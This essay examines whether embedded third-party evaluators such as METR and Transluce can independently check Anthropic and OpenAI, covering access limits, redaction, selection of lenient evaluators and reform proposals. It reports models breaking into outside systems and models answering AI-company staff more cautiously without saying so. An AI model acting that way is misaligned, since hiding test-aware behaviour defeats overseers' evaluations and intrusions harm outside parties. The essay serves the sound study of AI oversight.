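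In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them, but considers the programme well short of Altman's promise. Transluce agrees that its access is not "employee-like".

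Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiner. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, partly because Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. The same objection applies to OpenAI's assessors, whose agreements are short enough that OpenAI could just let them expire.

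### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies promised to monitor risks and to bring in outside auditors or evaluators to check whether their controls work. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

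The accord does not say who may carry out an independent assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so she would profit from rules that favoured accredited firms. The access developers have given assessors supports her point, though. Anthropic and OpenAI both cite the accord, but one has given METR nearly the same access as its own risk staff, while the other has given Transluce six weeks with selected material.

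Governments could supply the missing definition of an independent evaluator. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of a workshop on the qualifications and independence such evaluators should have.

### What METR has said about Anthropic

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR has reviewed parts of them. In May, METR (2026) examined the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had based this claim partly on a survey of its own staff. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted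 it because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed for METR what Anthropic's August report said about misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that the models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model did misbehave. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, the reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

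They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

If a model is safe mainly because it can't do much harm, its safety record is weak evidence that a more capable successor will be safe. METR's agreement with Anthropic about July's models therefore can't be applied to the next ones.

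METR had accepted weaker terms for this review than the ones Anthropic announced that month. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions after showing Anthropic a draft. This is good evidence that Anthropic will let a critical review appear. It is less useful for judging how often Anthropic does so, because the public might never have heard of a review that the company blocked.

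On 5 November METR published two more assessments, based on much deeper access. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that July's models posed a low risk of catastrophe but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

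METR described Anthropic's right to redact these assessments as covering any non-public information. That is much broader than the categories Anthropic had announced three weeks earlier, perhaps because the work began under different terms. Deeper access thus gave METR better evidence but left readers less able to check its reasoning. Redaction had mattered less in an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) stated that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

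In each of its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR accepted the company's main conclusion but criticised how the company reached it. An honest evaluator would do this if the models were fairly safe, but an evaluator anxious to keep its access might do the same, because criticism of a survey harms the company much less than a finding that its model is too dangerous to use. The reviews do show that METR doesn't simply approve whatever Anthropic sends it. They could show that METR is willing to reject a main conclusion only if the evidence in some case called for it.

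### Repeat business and access as a favour

The pollution auditors in Gujarat depended on the plants for their fees. An evaluator that refuses payment can still depend on an AI company for access, without which it has much less to study and publish. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Transluce will therefore be writing its first report while OpenAI is still deciding how much access to give it next time. This gives Transluce a reason not to report frankly, though it may do so anyway.

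Future jobs are another possible reward. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises AEF-1, a standard that evaluators wrote to show that they are independent. Its employment check overlooks recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, he argues, so an evaluator could pass while negotiating for a job at the company under review. The standard also allows an evaluator's donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. OpenAI's own protocols, by contrast, provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

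*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, an earlier post by Bak-Coleman (2026), argues that many evaluators share funders and staff with one another and with the industry. It traces much of the money to effective altruism, a movement whose donors have often worried about AI catastrophe. These ties could influence an evaluator's reports in either direction. A donor with shares in an AI company might prefer mild reports, while one who fears human extinction might prefer alarming ones. The money may have more effect on which dangers evaluators study than on what they conclude.

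Letting companies choose their evaluators can weaken oversight even if no evaluator changes their judgements in response to rewards. Suppose 100 honest evaluators each review one flawed safety report per round. Fifty are strict and object 80 per cent of the time, and fifty are lenient and object 40 per cent of the time. If companies rehire only those who raised no objection, about 10 strict and 30 lenient evaluators remain after one round, and 2 strict and 18 lenient ones after two. Those remaining would object to an average of 44 per cent of flawed reports, down from 60 per cent for the original group.

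This failure is structural because it comes from the rule that companies choose their own evaluators. Higher pay or a ban on job offers would do nothing about it. METR's experience so far is evidence against such a failure, since Anthropic gave it more access in October, after METR's severe review in May. But METR is unusually well known, and Anthropic had publicly promised to admit evaluators like it. Companies might find it easier to drop a small, little-known group.

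### Difficulties for honest evaluators

Even evaluators with secure funding and no stake in future access would depend on the developer for most of their evidence. METR based its October review solely on Anthropic's internal risk report. If Anthropic had overlooked a problem, METR would probably have missed it too.

Developers do overlook problems. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work, Anthropic reported three incidents in which the models had broken into outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some relevant transcripts, which staff came across in August while assembling material to share with METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident. METR's involvement therefore helped before METR had reviewed anything, because Anthropic had to gather its records for an outsider.

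Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and an automated scan flagged 9.2 million for closer review. Six people who each read one transcript a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need almost 13 years to read all the flagged ones. Anthropic used Claude to review them. An outside team would also have to rely on AI for a job this size, and if it used the developer's own model, it might miss the same problems that model misses.

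Testing methods are also immature. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. One reason is that a model may behave differently when it knows who is testing it. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment in which Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer people from AI companies more cautiously. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the behaviour harder to detect.

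Closer access doesn't solve this problem, and it may make auditors less willing to criticise the company. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to talk to people more than they need documents. But he also expects auditors who have a desk at the company and go to staff drinks to find it hard to criticise their new friends. Lilian Edwards, a law professor who also directs a consultancy, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". In a passage that Gyges quotes, METR acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Alternating between two evaluators, as American bank regulators do, might limit such friendships, but each new team would have to learn the company's systems from scratch.

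An accurate report can also have no effect. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators in companies may achieve little if their findings have little influence on the companies' decisions. The agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI cover what evaluators can see and publish, and the companies still decide what to do about the findings.

### Three proposals for reform

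The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that Transluce founded and chairs, wants to protect evaluators from interference by the companies they assess. Its open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), calls for evaluators that no AI company owns or governs, that have no other significant business with the company under review, and that accept no reward that depends on their findings. The letter also asks each company to admit several organisations and let them say publicly where they disagree. According to DoNews' *AI评估机构论坛发布第三方风险评估最低标准* (2026), an automatically generated news summary, the letter also calls for the same access as employees, a direct line to the board and legal protection from retaliation.

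These conditions address the crudest rewards, but companies would still choose their evaluators and could still decline to invite them back. Two months after the letter, Transluce itself accepted access that it does not consider comparable to an employee's. That may have been the right decision, since limited access to OpenAI is better than none. But it suggests that evaluators can't enforce their minimum conditions when companies can refuse them.

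Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh argue in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) that the problem arises because companies choose and pay their own evaluators. They propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, fund them from industry fees and assign them to companies. The proposal resembles the Gujarat reforms and addresses both evaluators' fear of losing clients and the gradual selection of lenient evaluators. In the example above, neutral assignment would keep the average rate of objection at 60 per cent.

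The fees would be opt-in, however, so a company that expected a harsh report could stay out. Assigned auditors would also need the company to give them access to its systems, even though it had not chosen them. The clearinghouse would be under direct government oversight, and according to the proposal, recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. A White House that can tell its own testing centre to stop publishing might also pressure a clearinghouse.

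The Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit that belongs to the Forum, puts more emphasis on design. Its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important risks or protect AI companies more than it protects people. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change what employers did. Neither secure funding nor neutral assignment would have fixed that, because even an honest auditor can answer only the questions within the audit's scope. Desai similarly warns that customers may mistake a favourable report on a few controls for approval of the whole system.

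An experiment could show how much each cause matters. Several developers could each choose one evaluator, let a neutral body assign another, and give both the same access to the same model. If the chosen evaluators were consistently milder, the companies' power to choose would be the likely reason. To tell whether those evaluators feared losing access or were picked because they were lenient, the experiment would have to promise some of them future work. If both groups missed flaws that were discovered later, the more likely causes would be poor methods, too little time or missing evidence, and changing who picks the evaluator would not help.
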